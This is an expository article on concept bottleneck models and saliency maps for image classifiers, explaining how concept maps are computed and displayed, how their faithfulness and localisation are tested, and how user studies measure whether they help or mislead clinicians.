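# Saliency maps for concept predictions: whether they help users and when they mislead them

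## What is a concept prediction, and what is a saliency map supposed to add?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. Given a close-up photograph of a skin lesion, it may answer "melanoma" or "nevus" (an ordinary mole). Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which learn from many labelled examples and reach each answer through millions of small calculations, none of which a person could read as a reason. The field of explainable AI tries to let people check such answers, and some recent image models combine two of its tools, concepts and saliency maps. A concept is a property that a person can name or recognise, such as "grey patterns" in a lesion or "curved beak" in a bird, and that the model scores for each image. A saliency map is a picture laid over the image that shows how much each region contributed to a chosen output.

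A concept prediction is the model's score for a concept, usually a number from 0 to 1. The task label is the model's final answer, such as "melanoma". A saliency map can explain either one. A concept map marks the regions that contributed to a single concept prediction, and a label map does the same for the task label.

### Concepts between the image and the answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) set out the design that is now usual. Older systems for recognising faces and animals had already used named attributes as an intermediate step, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, takes the image x and returns a list of concept predictions, c = g(x). The second, f, takes that list and returns the task label, y = f(c). Because f never receives the image, x can affect the label only through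 the concept predictions, which are therefore called the bottleneck.

Suppose a dermatologist loads a photograph of a lesion. The part g returns 0.91 for "grey patterns", 0.74 for "black dots at the edge" and 0.08 for "white lines", and scores of 0.5 or more count as present. For f, take the rule in the melanoma system that Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built: answer "melanoma" if at least two melanoma features are present. Two are, so the task label is "melanoma". The dermatologist then looks again, decides that the dots are specks of dirt, and sets the 0.74 to 0. A change of this kind is an intervention. The model recomputes f with one feature instead of two, and the answer flips to "nevus". (The scores are invented. In most concept bottleneck models f is also a small network that learns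 how to weigh the concepts, where Chanda and colleagues wrote a rule by hand.)

An intervention shows how the model's prediction would change if it had scored a concept differently. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a radiologist might learn that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not scored the space in the knee joint as too narrow. She learns nothing new about the knee, because the intervention changes only a number inside the model.

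Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. On knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, their best bottleneck models graded arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network, with a root-mean-square error of 0.42 against 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 3. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error to about 0.3. But those corrections came automatically from the recorded true values, not from a radiologist. A real user may not always know the right value, so the gain in practice may be smaller.

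Training g requires concept labels, which can be assigned per image or per class. With per-image annotation, each picture gets its own list of concepts; radiologists read every knee X-ray separately, for example. With per-class annotation, all pictures of a class share one list. For the birds, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote, so if more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow got it. Per-class annotation takes less work, but the labels can be wrong for an individual picture. Furby (2025), in *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, gives the example of a flower collection in which every rose counts as red, even the yellow ones. A model that learns from such labels has to score "red" highly on a yellow rose, which it can only do by using features other than redness.

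To discover concepts, an algorithm instead searches an already trained network for recurring patterns, with no names given in advance. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) starts from the images that the network assigns to one class and cuts them into crops. It records the network's activations for each crop in a table A, then approximates A as the product of two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers. W holds the concepts, as directions in the network's activations, and U holds the amount of each concept in each crop. A person then looks at the crops with the largest amounts of a concept and decides what they have in common. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues thought they recognised the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

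In a concept bottleneck model, people name a concept before training pushes its score to match, whereas they name a discovered concept only after finding the pattern, which they may misread. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) say they chose names such as "red spot" based on their own subjective understanding of example images. Discovered concepts are also harder to adjust. Koh and colleagues point out that even when some combination of neurons tracks a concept well, it is unclear how to change that concept alone.

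### What the score leaves out

The dermatologist in the example can see from the list of scores which features the model detected and how strongly. She can also change a score to find out whether the answer depends on it. But she can't tell from the scores which part of the photograph produced the 0.91.

This matters because people tend to assume that the model identifies a concept the way they would. Furby describes a user who reads "beak shape" and assumes the model looked at the beak, as a birdwatcher would, when the score may come from the background or another part of the bird. A radiologist could make the same mistake with an X-ray and trust the model too much. The ordinary training of g doesn't prevent this, since the labels record whether a concept is present but not where. The same 0.91 for "grey patterns" could come from a grey area in the middle of the lesion or, if rulers and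 grey patterns often occurred together in the training images, from a ruler at the edge of the photograph.

A concept map is supposed to supply the missing location.

### Where without why

Label maps have the opposite defect, giving a location but no reason. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known statement of this objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She shows a photograph of a dog with two label maps, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so the husky map explains its answer no better than the flute map does. Rudin argues that saliency maps often look alike for different answers because they tend to highlight edges, which are the same whatever the answer. She also objects to the habit of showing maps only for the correct answer, because it leads viewers to overrate both the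 method and the model.

Even a map that differs between answers can leave the reason for an answer unclear. Achtibat and colleagues computed one for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. It highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether colour, shape or both mattered. For this model, the label maps highlighted the head or upper body of almost every bird, whatever the species.

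Separate maps for each concept can help explain a mistake when a map for the predicted label does not. Fel and colleagues took a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a network had labelled "shovel". The label map gave no clue to the mistake, but two concept maps did. One marked the ground, as a concept the researchers interpreted as "dirt", and the other marked the legs of the spacesuit, as "ski pants". Dirt is common in photographs in the "shovel" class, and people often wear ski pants to clear snow from a driveway. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) also estimates how much each concept contributed to the prediction. In its example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the network's raw score for "dalmatian".

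Chanda and colleagues call the missing reason the "interpretability gap" and argue that it invites confirmation bias in doctors, the tendency to take new evidence as support for what one already expects. For example, a system might answer "melanoma" with a label map that highlights the lower left of the lesion. The dermatologist expects a genuine warning sign there, looks closely, and finds one. She concludes that the system relied on this sign, but she has supplied the reason herself. If the highlighted region contains no medically relevant feature, she has no basis for inferring the system's reason. If it contains both a real feature and a surgical pen mark, she can't tell which one led to the answer, and only the real feature would make the answer worth trusting.

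Their remedy is a system that lists the features it detected, in dermatologists' vocabulary, and outlines a region for each. When an outline is labelled "grey patterns", the doctor no longer has to guess which property of the region mattered.

Chanda and colleagues cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who would rather validate the model thoroughly and avoid the problems that explanations bring. The remedy also has a weakness, because a dermatologist who reads "grey patterns" next to an outline will look for grey inside it and, if she finds some, assume that the model's score came from it. This is the same inference as before, at a lower level. Naming the concept and showing its place closes the gap only if the outline marks the pixels that g used.

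### Three claims in one picture

Whoever puts a concept map on a screen therefore asserts three things, usually without spelling them out:

1. The concept is in the image.
2. It is in the marked place.
3. The model used the marked place to arrive at its score.

An expert's label can confirm or refute the first claim, that the concept is present in the lesion. The existence of a map is no evidence for this claim, because software can draw a map for any score, including a mistaken one. The second claim is about localisation, or how well the map matches the region the concept names, and one can check it against an outline drawn by an expert. The third is about faithfulness, or how well the map reflects what the model used. Testing this requires experiments on the model, because examining the lesion can't show what the model used. For example, Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels marked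 by their system's maps and measured how far its output fell.

The first two claims can be true when the third is false. Suppose the lesion has a grey area in the centre and the map marks the centre, but g computed its score from the ruler in the corner. A dermatologist who checks the map against the photograph will find nothing wrong. If the map marked the ruler instead, it would look absurd but be more useful, because she would know to ignore the score.

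A map is plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Some map methods act in effect as edge detectors, producing much the same picture whatever the network has learned. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, a study of maps for melanoma, cautions that doctors may mistake a map of edges for a medical finding, because features at the border of a lesion are often signs of melanoma. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes an "illusion of interpretability" and sees the greatest risk where a map happens to fit clinical intuition.

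Even if all three claims are true, a concept map does not show how much the concept mattered for the task label. That depends on f, so the user needs the weights in f or an intervention to find out.

### How a study can tell whether the map helped

A map could satisfy all three claims and still not help anyone. Testing whether it helps requires a study with people, and some fields have hardly any such studies. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, found no study that examined whether seeing a model's output made clinicians' diagnoses more accurate. Researchers who do run user studies measure several different kinds of benefit.

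The most direct measure is the accuracy of person and model together, which is the share of cases that the person answers correctly while seeing the model's output. It means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of the person alone and of the model alone. Chanda and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that the doctor diagnoses correctly, so that the more common diagnosis does not dominate.

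Agreement is the share of cases in which the person's answer equals the model's. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) call it alignment in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* and treat it as a stand-in for trust. They also compare it with the model's accuracy, which can show whether people are repeating the model's errors. If a model is right in 70% of cases and people agree with it in 80%, they must be repeating its errors in at least 10% of all cases.

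Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong. A study can measure it by how often users agree with the model's wrong predictions, provided there are enough of them. Showing users how the model works doesn't always prevent over-reliance. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a talk in which Ghassemi cited an experiment where people caught fewer obvious errors from a model that displayed its formula than from one that displayed nothing.

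Other measures test what the person has understood. In an output-prediction test, participants study some images with the model's answers and explanations, then predict its answers for new images. They score a point for a correct prediction even when the model's answer is wrong, so the test measures knowledge of the model rather than skill at the task. In a concept-recognition test, participants say whether an image contains a concept, or which concept a display represents.

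In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used both tests with 125 people recruited online. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and the ticks determined which of four scene categories the explanation pointed to. With eight concepts on the list, that category matched the model's answer 64.8% of the time. People who saw only example images for each category reached 60.0%, but individual results varied so widely that Ramaswamy and colleagues report little to no advantage from the concepts. Participants spotted 71.7% of the concepts in an image when they had eight to check and 56.8% when they had 32. None of these displays included a saliency map, but one might help people find the concepts they overlook in a long list.

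Finally, researchers ask users for ratings. Chanda and colleagues had doctors rate their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the system for each image. Furby and colleagues used the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire with statements such as "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". Ratings are easy to collect, and they matter because doctors will ignore a system they distrust. But they measure how a person feels about the display, which may have little to do with how well the person performs.

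These measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A doctor judges 100 lesions with a model that is right on 80 of them and wrong on 20. She does this once with only concept scores and once, on comparable lesions, with a saliency map for each score as well.

| | Concepts only | Concepts plus map |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (80 lesions) | 70 | 76 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong (20 lesions) | 6 | 12 |
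| Agreement | 76% | 88% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 60% |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Accuracy of doctor and model together | 84% | 84% |

When she used to hesitate, she now sees a bright patch on the map, finds something in it and agrees with the model. As a result, she gets six answers right that she would otherwise have missed, but gets another six wrong that she would otherwise have got right. She is more confident and agrees with the model more often, but her patients are no better off.

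The arithmetic is general as long as there are only two possible answers. Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right, r the share of those in which the person follows it, and o the over-reliance. Then

agreement = p·r + (1 − p)·o

accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − o)

When people over-rely on a model more, their agreement with it rises and their accuracy falls by the same amount. A study that reports only a rise in agreement does not show whether people followed the model more when it was right or when it was wrong.

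To isolate the effect of a saliency map, a study has to hold the concepts fixed and add only the map. If the doctor's first round in the example had shown only the word "melanoma", any change in the second could have come from the concept names rather than the maps. Furby and colleagues compared two groups that both saw concept scores and could intervene on them, and only one of the groups also saw maps. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors went from a bare diagnosis to a display with both named features and outlined regions, so their study can only measure the combined effect. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gave maps to half of its participants. That half answered correctly more often, though still only 60.7% of the time, but the maps explained the classifier's answers, not concept scores.

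Researchers also can't determine how much the map contributed by asking users afterwards. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, clinicians saw saliency maps together with a second display that rated the relevance of each facial region. Their usefulness ratings for the two were strongly correlated, and they used the two names interchangeably in their written comments.

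## How is a map for one concept computed and displayed?

For most concept bottleneck models, software separate from the model computes the saliency map. After the part g returns its list of concept scores, this software estimates how much each pixel contributed to one of them. Researchers developed most of this software to explain task labels, but it works for concepts too. The method in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) can explain any differentiable output of a network, even a single word in a caption. The formulas below use c_j, the score for concept j, such as "grey patterns", in place of the class score in the original papers. The software usually takes the raw score, before the network converts it to a value between 0 and 1.

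### Gradients

The simplest method calculates how much c_j would change if one pixel value x_i changed very slightly. This is the gradient:

M_i = ∂c_j/∂x_i

A large value means the score is sensitive to the pixel. But a pixel can contribute to a score without the score being sensitive to it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a tiny network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if the input were 0. Similarly, part of a lesion may be so clearly grey that slightly more or less grey would not change the score for "grey patterns", and a gradient map would leave that part dark.

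Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients instead. The method starts from a baseline image x′ without any content, usually a black one, fades it gradually into the real image and adds up the gradients along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂c_j(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the tiny network, the gradient is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose. In general, the contributions of all pixels add up to c_j(x) − c_j(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

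The choice of baseline affects the map. A pixel with the same value as the baseline gets zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. With a black baseline, a map for "black dots at the edge" would leave out any perfectly black dot, even if the model relied on it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used random noise as the baseline for some of its bird maps.

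Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the credit between inputs. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and both are 0 in the baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while an older method from economics gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". Some proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each proof fixes the type of method and the path from baseline to image in advance.

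Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, altered an image by amounts too small to see and found that the gradients swung sharply, although the network classified every version correctly. Their remedy is to add random noise ε to n copies of the image and average the maps:

SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) × Σ_r M_i(x + ε_r)

They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that averaging more than 50 copies made little visible difference. But they judged the results by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so their comparison shows that the maps became more plausible but not whether they became more faithful. The averaging also works with other methods. Furby, for example, combined it with integrated gradients to map bird concepts.

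### Grad-CAM by hand

Grad-CAM traces the score back to the last convolutional layer rather than all the way to the pixels. This layer holds a stack of small grids called channels, each of which records where in the image the network detected one learned pattern. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because its patterns are fairly abstract but still have a position.

The method first gives each channel A_k a weight, which is the average gradient of the concept score over the channel's Z cells. It then adds up the weighted channels and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

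α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_cells ∂c_j/∂A_k

L_j = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

Here is an invented example with two channels of 2×2 cells, laid over a photograph of a bird. The first channel is active at the top left, over the head, and the second at the bottom right, over the tail:

A1 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]]

A2 = [[0, 0], [0, 2]]

If the gradients of the score for the concept "brown crown" are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 for the four cells of A1, the weight of A1 is their average, 0.5. If the weight of A2 is 0.25, the weighted sum is [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]]. For a second concept, "pointed wings", weights of 0.4 and 0.2 give [[1.6, 0], [0, 0.4]]. ReLU changes neither map because neither contains a negative number.

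Before display, software usually divides each map by its largest value. Both maps become [[1, 0], [0, 0.25]], so the user sees two identical pictures, each with a bright spot on the head and a faint one on the tail.

The pictures match because both concepts use the same channels in the same proportion, two to one. A model can easily learn this when two concepts usually occur together in the training images, since the same features then predict both. Furby found a similar pair in a photograph of a Bewick's wren. One of his models scored "brown crown" at 0.9973 and "pointed wings" at 0.9980, and the two maps looked alike, although he computed them with a different method. He concludes that the model had probably learned to predict both concepts from the same features. If so, the matching maps are faithful to the model, and a user who thinks one shows the crown and the other shows the wings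 has misunderstood it.

Scaling also hides how strong the evidence is. In the example, it hid the fact that the values for "pointed wings" were a fifth smaller than those for "brown crown". Weights of 0.005 and 0.0025 would have produced the same picture, even though the evidence would have been a hundredth as strong.

Grad-CAM is also an approximation because it averages the gradients over the whole channel. The top-left cell of A1 had a gradient of 0.8 and an activation of 4, so multiplying the two would have given 3.2 instead of 2.

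### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score and divide it up, layer by layer, until they reach the pixels. The share that a neuron gets is its relevance R. Each neuron k passes its relevance back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

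R_i←k = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_ik is the weight of its connection to neuron k. If a neuron has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, they receive relevance 3 and −1. Negative relevance is evidence against the concept. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of all pixels adds up to c_j.

The formula is undefined when the contributions cancel out, because the denominator is then zero. One variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator. Another, the αβ-rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately and can leave out the negative ones. Bach and colleagues define the method by the requirement that relevance is conserved, which many formulas can meet. They describe a poor one that gives every input's relevance the same sign as the prediction. The relevances add up to the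 correct total, but the map can't show evidence against the prediction.

The choice of rule can decide whether maps for different outputs differ. When Furby used a single rule for the whole network, the maps for different concepts looked much the same. For a photograph of people in canoes in front of a bridge, using one αβ-rule throughout gave the same map for "canoe" and "suspension bridge". When he used different rules for the early, middle and final layers, the bridge counted as evidence for "suspension bridge" and the people in canoes as evidence against it, while the map for "canoe" showed the reverse. Matching maps can therefore come from the method as well as from shared features, and a user can't tell which from the maps. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that two networks with identical outputs for every image can get different relevance maps if their internal wiring differs.

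### Maps that add up by design

The methods so far explain an ordinary network after training. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, change the network itself so that its own calculation yields the map. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the results. A B-cos neuron does the same with weights ŵ scaled to length 1, and then multiplies the sum by a measure of how closely the inputs match the weights:

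output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The cosine is 1 when x and ŵ point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For B = 2 and the input (3, 4), which has length 5, weights of (1, 0) give a cosine of 0.6 and an output of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Weights of (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the input, give an output of 5, the highest possible. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the task, which makes the maps easier to recognise.

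For any given image, all the cosines are fixed numbers. Each layer then amounts to multiplying its input by a matrix, and multiplying all these matrices together gives a single matrix W(x) for the whole calculation. The contribution of pixel value i to concept j is

s_i = W_ji(x) × x_i, with Σ_i s_i = c_j

The sum is exact only if the network has no biases, which are constants that ordinary networks add to their scores and that don't come from any pixel. Böhle and colleagues left them out, and their B-cos versions of common networks were about as accurate as the originals. Their best models correctly classified more than 80% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. To get an exact sum from an ordinary network, a developer has to change its layers and train it in that form.

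*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses B-cos networks for discovered concepts. It inserts a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. The later layers receive only this combination, so the model's prediction is computed from the concepts. The pixel contributions add up to each concept's activation, and the concept contributions add up to the raw score for the task label. In one example, the concept "yellow" accounts for 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The user therefore learns where in the image a concept came from and also how much it mattered for the label, which an ordinary concept map does not show.

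Even an exact contribution doesn't show how much the output would change if the pixel were removed, because W(x) changes with the image. In the example with weights (0.6, 0.8), the two inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2 to the output of 5. Setting the second input to 0 reduces the output to 1.08, not 1.8, because the cosine falls to 0.6.

### From numbers to a picture

All these methods produce a table of numbers, and a designer has to decide how to turn it into colours.

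In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scaled each map to the range from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this hides that integrated gradients add up to the output, but argue that it doesn't affect how people perceive the picture. Their argument is less convincing when several concept maps appear side by side. On a common scale, "pointed wings" in the Grad-CAM example would peak at 0.8 and "brown crown" at 1, but the map of a weak concept would be almost blank. Furby kept separate maps but printed the predicted value under each, so readers can at least see the score.

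A few extreme values can also make the rest of a map almost black. Smilkov and colleagues suggest capping values at the 99th percentile, which makes the top 1% of pixels look equally important.

Colours can show whether a region raised or lowered the concept's score. Furby uses red for positive values and blue for negative ones, as does *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images. Some displays show only absolute values, which Smilkov and colleagues found clearer for ordinary photographs. A region that lowered the score for "grey patterns" would then look the same as one that raised it. Smilkov and colleagues also warn about multiplying the map by the image. This makes the map look sharper, but the sharp edges may come from the photograph and not from the model.

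Grad-CAM maps need enlarging, because the grid is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14×14 cells, so on an image 280 pixels wide each cell would cover a square of 20×20 pixels. Their software fills in the pixels between cell centres by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the nearest cells. Enlarging the map [[1, 0], [0, 0.25]] to 3×3 in this way gives

[[1, 0.5, 0], [0.5, 0.31, 0.13], [0, 0.13, 0.25]]

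The middle now has a value of 0.31, higher than the bottom-right corner, although neither channel was active in the middle. The user sees a smooth glow spreading from the head across the body and may think the model used the body too.

An outline is easier to read than a heatmap, but drawing one requires choosing a threshold. To draw boxes around objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum and boxed only the largest connected region. In the 2×2 example, a 15% threshold keeps both the head and the tail, while a 30% threshold removes the tail, making it look as if the model used only the head. An outline also makes everything inside it look equally important.

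The bird models have a separate concept for each beak colour, and a designer may want to merge the maps for these concepts into one. Margeloiu and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first is a plain average, which gives every colour's map equal weight. With three colours, two thirds of the weight goes to the other two even when the model scores black much higher. The second weights each map by the softmax of the concept scores, a formula that turns scores into shares adding up to 100%. These shares depend on whether the designer uses raw or converted scores. Suppose the raw scores for black, grey and red are 3, 1 and −2. Their shares are 88%, 12% and 1%, so the map for black dominates. If the designer first converts the scores to values between 0 and 1, which gives 0.95, 0.73 and 0.12, the shares are 45%, 36% and 19%.

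The designer must also decide how to handle concepts the model predicts to be absent. A bird model scores all 112 concepts for every photograph, and software can draw a map for each. Suppose that in the Grad-CAM example a third concept, "striped breast", has weights of −0.5 and 0.25. The weighted sum is [[−2, 0], [0, 0.5]], so the evidence against the concept is four times as large as the evidence for it. ReLU removes the −2, and scaling turns the 0.5 into a 1. The user sees a bright spot on the tail for a concept the model predicted to be absent, and may well think the concept is present. A red and blue map would avoid this by showing the negative evidence. Leaving out the maps of absent concepts would also avoid it, but a user who thinks the model missed a concept then couldn't see what counted against that concept.

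### Randomising the weights

None of these choices makes a map more faithful, and a map can look convincing without being faithful. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple test in which they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. If a map stays the same after the network has lost what it learned, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

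Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed. Its maps hardly changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. For integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once, but the outline of the bird was still recognisable after several rounds of randomisation. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken a map from the randomised network for one from the trained network.

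*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result of a sanity check depends on the images and the task. In a modified test, where each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too.

Researchers still use the test, and recent results vary by method. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, applied it to 40 apple images and compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank all pixels in the same order and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. After randomising only the final classifier, the correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM but 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad maps changed substantially only after earlier layers were randomised too, and the study concludes that much of what they show is image structure rather than what the classifier learned. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a correlation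 of about 1.00 for one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation after randomising the last three layers, which means the maps barely changed.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. Random noise generated from the weights would also pass. A method that draws the same map for every concept could pass too, because the test compares two networks, not two concepts.

### Deleting the marked pixels

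The other common test changes the image. Software ranks the pixels by their value on the map, covers the highest-ranked ones step by step and records the score:

Deletion(k) = c_j(image with its k top-ranked pixels replaced)

In the deletion test, if covering the marked 5% of the image lowers the score for "grey patterns" from 0.91 to 0.2, and covering a random 5% barely changes it, the marked pixels mattered. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the top-ranked pixels first. Researchers summarise both tests by the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025). The scrambling test that Chanda and colleagues ran on their melanoma system is the same kind of test.

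Sundararajan and colleagues identified the main problem in 2017. An image with holes in it looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall simply because the image is strange. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the fillings which remove information most effectively also make the image unfamiliar to the network most quickly. Filling the holes more naturally with a generative model did not remove this trade-off. Because the insertion test starts from an unfamiliar image, it gives higher scores to maps whose first few pixels make the image look normal again.

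The filling used to cover part of an image may itself introduce the concept that the map is supposed to explain. Uniform grey, a common filling, could create "grey patterns", and black could create "black dots".

Faithfulness scores also depend on how the test is done. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, shows that different faithfulness tests rank the same map methods in different orders. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) computes maps by optimising the insertion and deletion curves directly. It evaluates them with two kinds of filling because the choice affects the scores. A good score is weaker evidence for such a map, since the method was built to achieve it.

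Even a reliable score would measure only the network's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that neither test constrains how the network computes that output. A high insertion score shows that the marked pixels are enough to produce the output under that test, but the network may use different internal features when the rest of the image is removed than it used on the full photograph.

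For discovered concepts, Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests. They argue that nobody knows how to remove one concept completely without disturbing others, and they cite work that hid a model's reliance on undesirable features by altering it to behave differently on unnatural inputs. They instead leave the image unchanged, use a simple linear formula to reconstruct the model's scores for all classes from the concepts, and measure the error. To test this measure, they gradually replaced the concepts with random ones, which should steadily lower the reported faithfulness. Only their measure showed this decline. By this measure, many methods with visually compelling concepts were not faithful. But it tests the link between the concepts and the task label, so it can't show whether a concept map marks the right pixels.

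## Does the map mark the part of the image that the concept names?

A saliency map for the concept "wing pattern" should mark the wing. Between 2021 and 2025, three groups checked such maps on photographs of birds and found that most did not mark the named part. Experiments with playing cards and chest X-rays traced much of this failure to the training data and showed that, with better data, a map can mark the correct feature.

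### Scoring a map's position

The strictest common measure of localisation is intersection over union. An expert outlines the region A that the concept names, and a threshold turns the map into a region B. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the wing takes up 2,000 pixels and the map marks the whole bird, which takes up 10,000 pixels including the wing, the score is 0.2. A map that marks exactly the wing scores 1.

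Most research on concept maps uses the bird photographs on which Koh and colleagues tested their models. This collection has no outlines, only a centre point for each of 12 body parts, so Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call intersection over union impractical there. Researchers instead measure how far the map's strongest pixel lies from the recorded point, or check whether the point falls inside the marked region. A map that marks the entire image always passes the second test, so the result means little unless the marked region has a fixed size and the researcher compares the hit rate with chance. Where outlines exist, researchers can also measure the share of the map's positive values that falls inside the outline.

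### Maps of whole birds

In the earliest test, in 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They drew maps for wing pattern, leg colour and bill shape, using training photographs on which the models had scored the concept correctly. The wing maps covered the entire bird. For leg colour, they tried plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and none marked the leg. It made no difference whether they had trained the two parts of the model, g and f, together or separately. Their study shows that maps can miss the part, but it doesn't establish how often, because they showed example pictures and gave no localisation score.

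*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with layer-wise relevance propagation. The best model got 96.85% of concept predictions right, yet its maps generally spread over the whole bird, with the strongest values, positive or negative, often on the eyes. Predictions for several concepts appeared to depend on the same pixels. One model produced similar maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings", and another did so for "brown back" and "solid breast pattern".

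On average, the strongest pixel lay about 100 pixels from the recorded point, in images 299 pixels wide and high. With integrated gradients, the distance was about a third larger. Someone who always pointed to the centre of the image would miss a randomly placed target by about 114 pixels on average, and probably by less in these photographs, where the bird tends to be near the middle.

Aysel and colleagues studied this question in 2025 with a different type of model, the post-hoc concept bottleneck. The developer starts with a trained bird classifier and, for each concept, collects about 100 images that show it and 100 that don't. A simple algorithm finds the direction in the network's activations that best separates the two sets, and the concept score is the image's position along that direction. To draw a map, Aysel and colleagues weight the last layer's channels by this direction, much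 as Grad-CAM weights them by gradients.

They matched 89 of the 112 concepts to a body part and checked whether the part's centre fell inside the most strongly marked region. The results below are for the concept that contributed most to each answer. The chance column shows how often a randomly placed region of that size would contain the centre.

| Share of the image marked | Expected by chance | Found |
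|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 8% | 13.3% |
| One quarter | 25% | 33.4% |
| One half | 50% | 59.0% |

The maps beat chance by only a few percentage points. A map for "grey leg" covered the whole body of a nuthatch, and one for "blue crown" highlighted an area near the leg.

Aysel and colleagues also checked whether the concepts behind a prediction were present in the image. Even when the model named the species correctly, its most important concept was present only 55.4% of the time, and on average 45.8% of its top five concepts were present. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

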